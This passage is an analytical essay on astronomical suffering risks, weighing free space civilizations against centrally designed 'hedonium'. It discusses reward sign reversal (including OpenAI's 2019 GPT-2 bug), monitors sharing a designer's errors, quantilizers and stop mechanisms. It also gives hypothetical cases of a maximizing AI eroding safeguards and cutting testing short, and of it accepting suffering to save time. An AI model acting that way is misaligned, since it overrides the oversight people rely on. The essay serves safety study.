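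Learning is much harder to control. Minds grow up, acquire new abilities, encounter new ideas and may exchange parts with one another. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the effects. To prevent unwanted ones, a civilization might have to ban experimentation, enhancement and social change, which would create what he calls a "fossilized world". The civilization would no longer be free, because it could no longer set its own ends. It also could not correct its moral mistakes. A slave-owning society that had fixed its values this way, for example, would never have abolished slavery.

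Bostrom also describes a voluntary safeguard, the *safety pact*. Before altering itself, a mind gives trusted friends, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the original mind would have rejected it. This works better against sudden changes than gradual ones. Suppose each new version of a mind keeps 99% of the previous version's concern for subordinate minds, and the friends or copy accept each loss as minor. After a hundred versions, only about 37% of the original concern remains. Minds that skipped safety pacts would also save time and effort, which might help them spread.

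Selection determines which of the resulting values become common, and a free civilization can influence selection within its own borders through ordinary laws. For example, Bostrom suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that can enjoy their lives. He doubts that a free market would be enough to protect such minds. Even if everyone wanted them to survive, each citizen would have a reason to let others pay. A subsidy could still fail in the long run if the groups that paid the tax outvoted everyone else, so the civilization would also need limits on copying or voting like those Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

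A single civilization can't stop selection between civilizations. Bostrom argues that a power that sacrificed some productivity to promote happiness would fall behind rivals that didn't. If it saw this coming, it might abandon its humane policies before anyone had overtaken it. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, or even a widely shared moral code that included the means to enforce itself. He acknowledges the danger that a singleton could become permanently oppressive.

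Bostrom's conclusion may be too strong for civilizations that can defend themselves. He distinguishes between losing resources one already has and holding a shrinking share of a growing total. With a strong defence, a humane civilization could keep its own stars while less humane rivals took most of the unclaimed ones. Competition wouldn't force it to change its laws, but the total suffering in space would depend mainly on how those rivals behaved.

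To prevent that outcome, a singleton would have to control settlers across enormous distances. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to create only descendants with the same desire. The singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. The colonists could disagree about everything else, but their commitment to the basic laws would be built in, as in a designed society.

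## How controlled welfare production could produce suffering

Controlled welfare production would avoid many of the dangers of free civilizations, because a designer would settle in advance most of what free societies fight over and vote on. A hedonium project under a single authority contains no rival powers that could go to war or threaten one another. It has no politics, so no faction can win power and bring back slavery. Its minds want no servants and play no games, so they have no reason to exploit anyone. They also have no children, so competition can't favor some values over others from one generation to the next.

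Another advantage is that the design is fixed, so engineers could study one unit for a thousand years before copying it exactly. A free civilization keeps inventing new kinds of mind, and inspectors would have to start again with each one.

Sotala and Gloor offer some support for central control. They expect competition to push a civilization in more or less random directions, and they think most random changes are bad because of the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that many things have to go right for a good result and a single mismatch can spoil it. A superintelligence that became a singleton could prevent almost any such outcome. But the principle also applies to a hedonium project, which needs the right theory of consciousness, the right theory of pleasure, a goal that expresses both, code without serious bugs, and protection against thieves. Its designer has the advantage of time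 to work on these requirements before production starts.

This case is strongest for hedonium. If the design calls for long lives full of friendship, the inhabitants may still grieve or bully one another, and they can't change the rules if the designer didn't foresee these problems.

### Wasted galaxies and painful ones

Most mistakes in a hedonium project would waste resources without hurting anyone. The hardware might feel nothing, or produce pleasure at a tenth of the intended strength. People who value happiness would consider either result an enormous loss, but neither would be an s-risk.

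Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, observe that theoretical work on badly specified goals typically doesn't separate suboptimal results from catastrophic ones. Their definition uses two benchmarks: the value if nobody deploys the AI, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. An unrelated course of events is usually far worse than not deploying the AI, because it would undo the improvements people have already made to their surroundings.

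An empty galaxy has no such improvements to undo. If the goal of a hedonium project turned out to be unrelated to welfare, the galaxy would end up about as worthless as it began, apart from any suffering in the probes and control systems. The outcome could be much worse only if the project created sentient minds and was wrong about what they felt.

Few possible mistakes fit this description, but a project that aims at intense feeling is much closer to them than one that makes paperclips. In an essay for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as about zero if nobody tries to teach an AI human values, zero if the teaching succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. He isn't sure that near misses are the worst outcome overall, because an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might still avoid torture, while an indifferent one would have no such inhibition.

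### Near misses and reversed aims

Tomasik gives two examples of a near miss. In *SignFlip*, an AI perfectly represents what people value, V, until a cosmic ray flips a sign and it starts to maximise −V, filling every galaxy within reach with torment. In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI has a skewed idea of a happy mind and builds brains with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in *SignFlip* because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

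The reversal in SignFlip is possible because a goal that ranks every outcome specifies the worst as precisely as the best. If matter can produce pain as efficiently as pleasure, a reversed hedonium project would be about as bad as the intended one would have been good. In a 2012 argument that Sotala and Gloor summarise, Shulman assumed this symmetry and concluded that even a weak bias towards kindness across civilizations could leave more happiness than suffering in total, though the minds in a reversed project would still suffer.

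OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a reversal of this kind on a tiny scale. Researchers were training a language model to write text that human raters would like, and they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty in the training objective, and the model continued to write natural language. Because the raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

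The bug did no lasting damage, and anyone who read the output could see that something was wrong. But it is a real case of a small error producing nearly the opposite of what was intended. The raters' instructions made the result worse, because the bug made the model aim for what the raters most wanted to avoid.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes a search for *euphorics*, inputs that language models prefer as strongly as possible. One is a passage about sunlight, fresh bread and good friends. The researchers also deliberately reversed the search to find *dysphorics*, inputs that the models strongly prefer to avoid. They don't claim that current models are conscious, and they warn against scaling up work on dysphorics. If a future model were conscious, changing the sign of the objective might be enough to turn a method for making it happy into one for making it miserable.

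A complete reversal of the goal still seems unlikely in a project whose builders know about the danger. Error-correcting memory would fix bits flipped by cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the goal and compare their versions. If the AI learned its goal gradually, the fault would probably show while the AI was still weak. The danger is greater if engineers load a finished goal into a system that is already highly capable.

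Even a very small chance of reversal could matter, though. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that perfectly opposed suffering could prevent only that millionth, while one whose goal was reversed would create as much suffering as it could. If the chance of reversal were more than one in a million, building such an AI would increase expected suffering.

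Misconfigured minds seem more likely than a reversed sign, because checking the sign wouldn't catch the error. Either failure would be hard to see from outside, and the minds would have no language to complain in and no way to leave.

### Mistaken theories of pleasure

To build hedonium, a designer has to choose a physical pattern and judge that it feels good. Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience pleasant. The philosophy paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts phenomenal theories, on which pleasures share a distinctive feel, with attitudinal theories, on which an experience is pleasant because of the subject's attitude towards it, such as wanting it to continue. The paper argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue goals, probably have no pleasure or pain if phenomenal theories are correct, but may have both if attitudinal theories are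 correct.

A designer who chose the wrong theory might fill a galaxy with machines that feel nothing, which would only be a waste. The mistake could become an s-risk if the machines instead felt something unpleasant. Craving is a plausible example. *Do bots feel bad?* notes that liking and wanting depend on different brain networks in mammals, and that some addicts may strongly desire a thing but feel little or no pleasure when they get it. A designer who measured pleasure by how hard a mind works to repeat an experience could therefore mass-produce craving. On a view that Sotala and Gloor trace to Epicureanism and Buddhism, craving for pleasure is itself a kind of suffering.

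Searching for the most pleasure per unit of energy could make such a mistake more likely. Pain, craving and pleasure can all hold attention and drive behaviour. If the designer's measure tracked a feeling's intensity better than whether it was good or bad, the search might select whichever intense feeling took the least energy to produce.

A designer could also confuse having a feeling with representing one. *Do bots feel bad?* reviews a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that a language model used the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions, a user's emotions and those of characters in a story. Strengthening the pattern for joy might create a mind that constantly represents joy, regardless of what it feels.

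Richer designs could fail because of mistaken values, even if the science behind them was right. In *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) warns that settlers might maximise pleasure when it is only a small part of what matters, or pursue many goods when only pleasure matters, and could spread either error irreversibly throughout the universe. These errors would mostly waste resources. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) are more concerned with AI that faithfully serves values that give little priority to preventing suffering. Such an AI might replicate lives containing severe, chronic suffering because it was optimising something else.

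Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams. A designer who similarly put virtue above relief from pain might fill a galaxy with virtuous but painful lives, and the system would be working as intended. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise argues that aligning AI with human intentions isn't enough to prevent s-risks.

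In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) recommends assuming that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and considers it a great mistake to commit to one vision today. His main concern is that a good future could fall far short of what is possible. His advice matters even more if the chosen vision might be painful.

Experts disagree so much that the designer's theory very likely contains some error. The chance that the error would cause pain is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows what different patterns of computation feel like, if they feel like anything. Such a failure may also be the hardest to discover, because any instrument for measuring the minds' welfare would probably rest on the same theory as the design. If the theory mistook craving for pleasure, the readings would show complete success.

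### Seizure of the machinery

Even a design that worked perfectly could be controlled by people who would misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that learning to make powerful AI do what people want would create another danger, because whoever controlled the AI could take over the world and run it as they liked. They might take over covertly, or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders.

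Someone who seized a hedonium project would meet even less resistance from its minds, because they wouldn't understand that their owner had changed. Citizens of a free civilization, by contrast, can fight back, hide or refuse to cooperate.

Many thieves would want only the hardware. They would probably delete the minds, which would destroy the happiness without necessarily causing any suffering. A sadist, or an extortionist whose target cared about the minds, would have a reason to keep them running and make them suffer. The project's own research might help them do this, because engineers who had learned to produce the most intense pleasure would probably have learned a lot about pain. An extortionist might need to capture only one site to make a threat credible.

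The danger of a seizure is probably greatest before launch, when a small group controls the design and a single coup or stolen password could corrupt every later copy. A designer could make the sites ignore all orders after launch, which would stop a hijacker from reprogramming them remotely but also prevent the designer from correcting a mistake. The probability of a seizure depends mainly on who controls the project and how many people want to take it from them, so engineering tests can't determine it. Neighbours might notice an armed attack on a site but see no change if an insider took over quietly.

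### Suffering accepted to save time

Suffering could also result from a correct calculation. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence with a goal like classical utilitarianism, which would prefer to avoid suffering, all else being equal. They cite Bostrom's suggestion that every second of delay in colonizing space loses the equivalent of 10¹⁴ potential lives. A system that took this figure literally might build its colonization robots with processes that suffer if that was the easiest method and a painless alternative would take longer to develop.

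Suppose the alternative would take one more year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the delay would lose about 3 × 10²¹ lives. If the system considered one robot's lifetime of suffering as bad as the loss of one life, it would accept up to 3 × 10²¹ suffering robots to start a year earlier. If it gave suffering a thousand times more weight, the limit would still be 3 × 10¹⁸ robots.

The example assumes that a painless design would take significantly longer to develop. A superintelligence might find one in seconds, or launch the first robots and send them improved software on the way. The robots' suffering would be easy to miss in tests of the hedonium, which would be as happy as promised. But an inspector could find the problem by reading the plans before launch, and a designer who cared about the robots could forbid the system to make them suffer to save time.

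A mandate to maximise would also give the system a reason to weaken every other safeguard. By the same calculation, another year of testing would mean 3 × 10²¹ fewer lives, so the system would continue testing only while it expected the results to be worth more than that. A designer who wants a thousand years of tests therefore can't let the system decide when to stop, because it would count every second of delay as a loss.

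### Testing before copying

Defenders of controlled production can reply that the designer should build a few units, check that they are happy, and only then make more. Researchers have begun developing similar checks for language models. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment. The two were reliably correlated, though more so in some models and conditions than in others. Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their tests measured welfare.

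Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more confident that such research can work. They study *functional welfare*, meaning welfare-like states that influence behaviour, whether or not the model feels anything. They propose checking whether several measures agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. They also propose checking whether a model trained to have higher or lower welfare still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history.

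In another test, researchers at the Center for AI Safety gave language models a command for ending a conversation, and the models were more likely to use it in conversations that they tended to rate as unpleasant. *Do bots feel bad?* objects that the models may just have learned which topics are inappropriate. It adds that the researchers didn't check whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person does by taking a painkiller for a headache.

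Most of these tests wouldn't work on hedonium, because its designer would have left out the abilities they rely on, such as using language and making choices. The designer could first test a fuller mind that can report its feelings and then strip it down, but the stripped-down version might have different feelings. Keeping a few minds that can report their feelings at every site could serve as a warning system only if their experiences matched those of the minds that can't.

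Even if the AI that runs the project passes its tests, that may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a railway junction with two switches and therefore four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and value the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Although it is right about three of the four settings, it will always choose the crash if it is powerful enough.

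With more switches, the error becomes very hard to find. Thirty switches have about a billion settings, so if only one had the wrong value, testing a million at random would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a single misjudged outcome can be enough for catastrophe. If they regard many outcomes as perfect, catastrophe requires the AI to misjudge all of those and at least one more. A designer with one narrow ideal, such as the most pleasure per unit of energy, therefore has less room for error than one who would be delighted with many different futures.

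These theorems show only that disastrous goals can pass a strict test. Cross and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce such goals, and they expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A designer could also search for errors more intelligently than by random sampling, for example by first inspecting the outcomes the AI values most. This would catch the railway error immediately but miss a mistaken theory of pleasure, because the inspector would approve of the AI's favourite outcome.

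### Stopping and safer designs

If testing fails, the project could stop at the first sign of trouble. After the bug in 2019, OpenAI suggested letting any rater interrupt training, much as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to halt production. Sotala and Gloor propose a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. They warn against a fallback goal of reducing suffering if other superintelligences exist, because those rivals could then create suffering to extort concessions.

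A stop mechanism works only if something triggers it. The raters at OpenAI could have stopped the process because they could read the text, but an inspector of hedonium would see only measurements. Even if the designer discovered an error after the probes had left, a site a thousand light-years away would go on producing suffering for at least a thousand years after the stop order went out. Automatic monitors at each site would react faster, but they would share any mistake in the designer's theory.

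The remaining reply is to start with a design that is far from painful states. Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete representation of human values. Without one, the AI couldn't work out which outcomes people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal wouldn't lead it to those outcomes. The proposal suits an AI with a limited task better than one that has to fill a galaxy with pleasure, because producing pleasure requires detailed knowledge of how to make minds feel.

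A hedonium project could adopt the narrower goal of Buhler's positive utilitarians, which has no term for pain. Tomasik points out that reversing this goal would produce a lack of happiness, whereas reversing classical utilitarianism would maximize suffering. The narrower goal would limit the harm from a reversed sign, but it would make misconfigured minds and suffering robots more likely because the system would have less reason to guard against them.

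Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard an AI optimises. One is a *quantilizer*, which picks an action from the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the best. In the example with thirty switches, a quantilizer that chose at random from the top 1% of settings would cause the crash about once in ten million choices. It would usually miss the best outcome too, so a designer who insisted on the maximum would reject it. A quantilizer would also be useless if the error affected all the leading options, for example if every pattern that scored highly under the theory were a form of craving.

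A designer might separate the knowledge of pleasure from the knowledge of pain. The system that builds digital minds would have a goal that counts only pleasure, while an independent monitor would look for suffering and could only switch hardware off. Reversing the builder's goal would then produce no torment, and a faulty monitor could at worst end happy lives or fail to end unhappy ones. The monitor would still need a correct theory of suffering, and anyone who hijacked it would gain a detailed description of what to build to cause suffering.

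## Many separate failures compared with one shared failure

A designer who misunderstood pleasure would repeat the mistake at every site of a hedonium project. Free civilizations would fail in different ways, through war, exploitation or a gradual change in values. But with enough of them, at least one would probably create suffering on an astronomical scale, even if each was very safe.

### "It only takes one"

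Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settlements around different stars would act independently, and that any of them could start a disaster that destroys an entire galactic civilization. Even if each settlement is very unlikely to do so, with enough settlements and enough time it is practically certain that one will. In an online discussion, Stone applied the same reasoning to suffering. If digital minds can suffer, Stone thinks at least one of thousands of advanced colonies would almost certainly create trillions of suffering minds.

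Let p be the chance that a settlement ever turns *hellish*, meaning that it creates suffering on an astronomical scale, and let n be the number of settlements. If their fates are independent, all of them avoid this outcome with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one turns hellish is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A critic in the discussion replied that the answer depends heavily on p and n. Stone had first mentioned thousands of colonies and later hundreds of millions, and the critic asked how the answer would change if p were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100. Nobody knows the true value of p. The table applies the formula to these three guesses.

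| Chance per settlement (p) | At least one hellish among 1,000 | At least one hellish among 100 million | Average number among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | Virtually certain | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10% | Virtually certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 0.1% | Virtually certain | 100 |

The critic's doubts are reasonable for a thousand settlements, but with 100 million, p would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion to keep the chance of at least one hellish settlement under 1%.

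Time has the same effect as extra settlements. Suppose 1,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance of turning hellish per century. The chance that at least one does so is about 0.1% in the first century but more than 99.99% over a million years. This assumes each settlement's risk stays constant. If the risk halved every century, perhaps because institutions became more stable, the chance that at least one settlement ever turned hellish would never exceed about 0.2%.

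Uncertainty about p also weakens Stone's conclusion. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers a similar problem, the chance that at least one powerful person is a "destroyer" who would ruin the future for everyone. As a "wild guess", it places the rate of destroyers between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. Using the same range for p, as an illustration, the chance of at least one hellish settlement is about 31% with 100,000 settlements, 56% with a million and 80% with ten million. The chance still approaches certainty as the number of settlements grows, but each tenfold increase adds only about 25 percentage points.

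Some uncertainties affect every settlement at once. If digital minds can't suffer, no settlement can create a digital hell. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer should therefore put the chance of a digital hell at no more than 50%, however many settlements there are.

### A low bar in a huge civilization

Another participant in the discussion agreed that some colony would almost certainly cause an s-risk, but thought this was weak evidence about the future as a whole. An s-risk is usually defined by comparing suffering with Earth's past, so a civilization can cause one more easily as it grows. For example, colonists might fill the space around one star with wildlife reserves that had ten billion times the living area of Earth. The animals there could suffer more in a single year than all the animals in Earth's history.

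This participant imagined a galaxy with 10,000 hellish star systems, 10 million heavenly ones and 10 billion that were ordinary but good. Judged by total well-being, it would still be a wonderful future. But the participant thought a galaxy without some overall system of government had a high chance of being bad on balance.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. One option is the chance that any disaster occurs. Another is expected suffering, the average across possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A third is the share of the civilization that goes wrong.

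In the imagined galaxy, the chance of a disaster is 100%, because disasters have already happened. If each star supported 10²⁵ minds and every mind in the hellish systems suffered, there would be 10²⁹ sufferers. Yet only about one in a million systems went wrong.

Each measure leaves something out. The chance of at least one disaster doesn't reflect whether one system turns hellish or 10,000 do. The expected amount of suffering can be the same for a small disaster that is certain and an enormous one that is very unlikely. The share can fall without anyone being better off, since adding another 10 billion good systems would halve it and leave just as many minds in torment.

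### The same average from very different risks

An invented example shows how the two arrangements can differ on these measures. Suppose a million star systems hold free civilizations, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of turning hellish. Another million hold copies of a single design for controlled welfare production, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that turns every site hellish.

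| Measure | A million free civilizations | One design at a million sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any hellish system | Virtually 100% | 0.01% |
| Expected number of hellish systems | 100 | 100 |
| Share of systems that turn hellish | Almost always close to 0.01% | Usually none, but all of them in one case in 10,000 |

The free civilizations would have between 80 and 120 hellish systems about 95% of the time. Controlled production would usually have none, but in the rare bad case it would have a million.

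The expected numbers match only because the example gives both arrangements the same chance of failure. Even then, the expected amount of suffering could differ, because some citizens of a hellish free system might live well, while a failed hedonium site might use all its computing power to produce agony. If a tenth of the minds in each hellish free system suffered and all the minds at a failed site did, controlled production would have ten times as much expected suffering.

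However, free civilizations that never turn hellish could still contain a lot of suffering. Suppose each ordinary system used 0.1% of its resources to run exploited minds in agony. Together, the ordinary systems would contain as much suffering as 1,000 systems devoted entirely to it, or ten times as much as the 100 hellish systems would contain if every mind in them suffered. The "it only takes one" argument is about the worst colony, but routine exploitation in the others might matter more. Controlled production could also add up to a lot of suffering if its control systems suffered at every site.

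### When failures are linked

The example treats the free civilizations as completely independent and the controlled sites as perfectly linked. Real cases would probably fall somewhere in between.

Suppose each of two sites has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, at least one site fails about 2% of the time, and both fail only 0.01% of the time. If the failures are perfectly linked, both sites fail 1% of the time and neither fails alone. The expected number of failures is 0.02 in both cases. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) derives the conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes the combined risk more catastrophic.

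Free civilizations would share an ancestry, so they might all inherit the same software, early laws and beliefs about which systems count as minds. Suppose the founders have a 99% chance of getting these right, in which case each civilization has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hellish, and a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, which raises that risk to 1 in 100. Among a million civilizations, the expected number of hellish ones would be about 100, but there would be only about one if the founders got things right and about 10,000 if they made the mistake. About 99% of the expected suffering would come from the unlikely case in which the founders were wrong.

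This link might weaken as the civilizations changed. Over a million years of separate history, some could discover the founders' mistake, though others could make new ones.

#### Disasters that spread

A disaster in one system could also cause disasters in others. Stone's main example is a civilization that releases self-replicating machines, which travel from star to star and attack everyone they find. These machines would mostly kill their victims, but similar machines could build places of torment.

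Let r be the average number of other systems that each hellish system turns hellish. If r is less than 1, the expected total is the original number divided by 1 − r. In the example with 100 original failures, r = 0.5 would give 200 hellish systems and r = 0.9 would give 1,000. If r were greater than 1, free civilizations would have the worst features of both arrangements, because a disaster would almost certainly start somewhere and could spread to every system within reach.

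The size of r depends on whether attackers would have the advantage in space. Stone thinks they eventually would, because technology will produce weapons that no defence can stop, but admits that most people consulted disagree. If Millidge is right that defenders have the advantage, r would probably be small. But a civilization could still spread harmful ideas to neighbours that its weapons couldn't defeat.

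The speed of light limits how far a single disaster can spread. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out that if probes fly apart in different directions at nearly the speed of light, a disaster that starts behind them may never catch them all. The expansion of the universe will also eventually separate groups of galaxies from one another. These limits would protect some distant settlements but do little for neighbours within a single galaxy.

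Stone also suggests that the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilization would be to end astronomical suffering. A single hellish system might therefore provoke someone to destroy all the good ones along with it.

#### Rescue

Neighbours could reduce the harm by rescuing the victims. Suppose 100 systems turn hellish and would each stay that way for a billion years, for a total of 100 billion years of hell. If neighbours freed half of the systems after a thousand years, the total would fall to just over 50 billion. Freeing the same half after a hundred years would make almost no further difference, so the total depends mainly on how many systems nobody ever rescues.

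That number could be large. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the distances between civilizations could severely reduce their ability to coordinate to prevent s-risks. The strong defences that stop a disaster from spreading would also make it harder to end.

If every site in a controlled project failed, no healthy site would be left to help the others. Free civilizations elsewhere might step in, but only if they could tell that the minds at those sites were suffering.

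#### Several designs

Copying one design everywhere creates what Stone calls "weakness by homogeneity". If a galaxy were optimised for one thing, such as simulated bliss, it would lose the variety that protects a society against different threats. A single computer virus or hostile superintelligence might then ruin it.

A controlled project could reduce this danger by using several designs. Suppose the million sites are divided equally among ten designs, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The chance that at least one design fails rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%, but each failure affects only 100,000 sites. The expected number of hellish sites is still 100, and the chance that all ten designs fail is negligible.

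Independence would be hard to achieve, though. Ten teams could write separate code and still rely on the same mistaken theory of pleasure. If half of each design's risk came from a shared theory, all million sites would still have a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing together. To reduce this chance further, the designer would need to base the designs on rival theories. Some of these theories would almost certainly be wrong, so some sites would probably produce little or no pleasure. A designer who wanted as much pleasure as possible might not accept this loss.

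A single design would also make mistakes easier to correct, because a correction for one site would work at all of them. If the sites accepted new instructions, the designer could repair the whole project with one message, though it would take longer to reach distant sites. By contrast, reformers who discovered a mistake shared by free civilizations would have to persuade each one separately.

### Which profile is worse?

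For someone who cares only about expected suffering, links between failures make no difference unless they change the average. In the million-system example, they would have no reason to prefer either arrangement if each hellish system contained the same amount of suffering. In practice, which arrangement is worse depends on how likely each is to fail and how much suffering each failure causes. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a single design would produce agony at all million sites would create as much expected suffering as 1,000 equally hellish systems among a million free civilizations. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk. Routine exploitation and spreading disasters could increase suffering among free civilizations, while rescue by neighbours could reduce it.

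Someone who fears the worst case should be more worried about the single design, because one mistake could affect everything. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann (2021) suggests asking what fraction of expected suffering comes from the worst 1% of possible futures. In the example, that fraction is 100% for the single design but only about 1.3% for the independent free civilizations, where almost every possible future contains roughly the same number of hellish systems. This ranking could reverse if disasters spread easily between free civilizations and the controlled sites used several independent designs.

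Baumann doubts that extreme outcomes dominate expected suffering as completely as they do in the single-design case. He suggests that future suffering may be the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. It would then follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few outcomes involve much more suffering than the rest. How much these outcomes dominate depends on the parameter σ, which is unknown. If σ were 1, the worst 1% of futures would account for about 9% of expected suffering, and if σ were 2, about 37%. Baumann recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst outcomes and the rest to others. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that even if a few futures are far worse than the others, most expected suffering need not come from one or a few causes.

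People might not choose the arrangement with the milder worst case. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for losses that vary less when the average loss is the same. It reviews studies of people's attitudes towards various social risks and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. In the example, a catastrophe-averse person would choose the free civilizations, accepting about 100 hellish systems to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million. Someone who mainly wanted there to be no hellish systems would choose the single design, which has a 99.99% chance of producing none.

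## Whether the gains of free societies justify the added risk

Someone could accept that free civilizations would cause more suffering than controlled welfare production and still prefer them. The argument for this position has three premises: free civilizations contain goods that controlled production lacks, the suffering they add is limited, and such goods can outweigh that suffering. The argument fails if any of them is false. A hedonist might reject the first premise, a pessimist about politics the second, and a Buddhist the third.

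### What free societies would add

Pluralists think some things besides pleasure are good in themselves. They would expect free societies to offer knowledge, friendship, achievement, variety, and a chance for the victims of a moral error to expose it. The pluralist gains are whatever value these things have beyond the pleasure they bring.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why disagreement about well-being will probably matter more in the future. Hedonists think well-being depends only on how experiences feel. Preference theorists think it depends on getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think that things like knowledge and friendship are good for people in their own right. Today all three would usually recommend the same policies, because money, education and health help with all three aims. But a civilization that could design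 minds from scratch might have to choose between these aims. It could fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. This could be vastly better than a society of rich and varied lives if hedonists are right, but almost worthless if objective-list theorists are right.

People's choices offer some support for pluralism. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* mentions people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences. They seem to want real friends and achievements as well as the feeling of having them. But some of their reluctance may come from having to leave their lives behind, which would not apply to hedonium because it never had a life to leave.

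The size of the pluralist gains also depends on how different goods combine. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so doing badly on one can ruin the whole. Suppose a free civilization scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of happiness, knowledge, friendship, achievement and variety, while hedonium scores 1 on happiness and 0.1 on the rest. If value is the average of the scores, the free civilization gets 0.8 and hedonium 0.28. If value is their product, the free civilization gets 0.33 and hedonium 0.0001. Multiplying also lowers the value of free civilizations, since few societies do well on everything.

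Controlled production could still include many of these goods if the designer chose rich lives over hedonium. It would necessarily lack only the goods that depend on the inhabitants controlling the design, such as self-government, kinds of life that no founder imagined, and the power to correct the founders' moral mistakes.

Forethought attributes much of the past progress against discrimination and cruelty to the victims' own persuasion, protests and strikes. Protest couldn't change a civilization whose design was fixed, and even in a free one it would help only minds that are able and willing to speak up. Still, correcting moral errors can prevent suffering, so it has value even for someone who doesn't value freedom for its own sake.

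### The hedonist's answer

A hedonist can agree that people want friendship and knowledge but insist that these matter only because of how they make people feel. On that view, hedonium would be the better use of resources because it would produce far more pleasure per unit of energy. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that mass-produced digital minds could together gain vast benefits from fairly small amounts of resources.

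MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others. The best use might be a whole planet with a long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said a few seconds of bliss during his epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. They suspect both men were exaggerating, but over half of respondents in a survey they cite rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

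These examples concern intensity rather than efficiency. As Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Carl Shulman, the hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy might do so through enormous numbers of mild pleasures. Forethought notes that the best friendships and works of art might also be far better than any that people know today. A pluralist could therefore argue that optimising for friendship would be just as impressive as optimising for pleasure. That would be a stronger argument for a designer who valued friendship than for a free civilization, whose citizens might prefer less valuable pursuits.

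### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how these disagreements affect the choice. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. For each arrangement, let *v* be the value of a star system that goes well and *r* the expected share of systems that turn hellish. Let *d* be the badness of one hellish system and *w* the extra moral weight that someone gives to suffering. With F for free civilizations and C for controlled production, freedom wins if:

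(1 − r_F)v_F − (1 − r_C)v_C > wd(r_F − r_C)

The gains of free civilizations justify the added risk if the extra value they produce in systems that go well exceeds the extra suffering they produce, multiplied by its moral weight.

Suppose a good free system is worth 1 and a good controlled system 0.1, as a pluralist might think. Suppose also that controlled production never fails, while one free system in 10,000 turns hellish. The left side is then 0.9999 − 0.1 = 0.8999, and the right side is *wd*/10,000. If a hellish system is as bad as a good free one is good, *d* is 1, and controlled production is better only if *w* is more than about 9,000. If a hellish system is a thousand times as bad as that, *w* only has to be more than about 9.

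The table shows how the threshold changes with other assumptions. Controlled production never fails in any of the rows.

| Assumptions | Controlled production wins if *w* exceeds (d = 1) | Controlled production wins if *w* exceeds (d = 1,000) |
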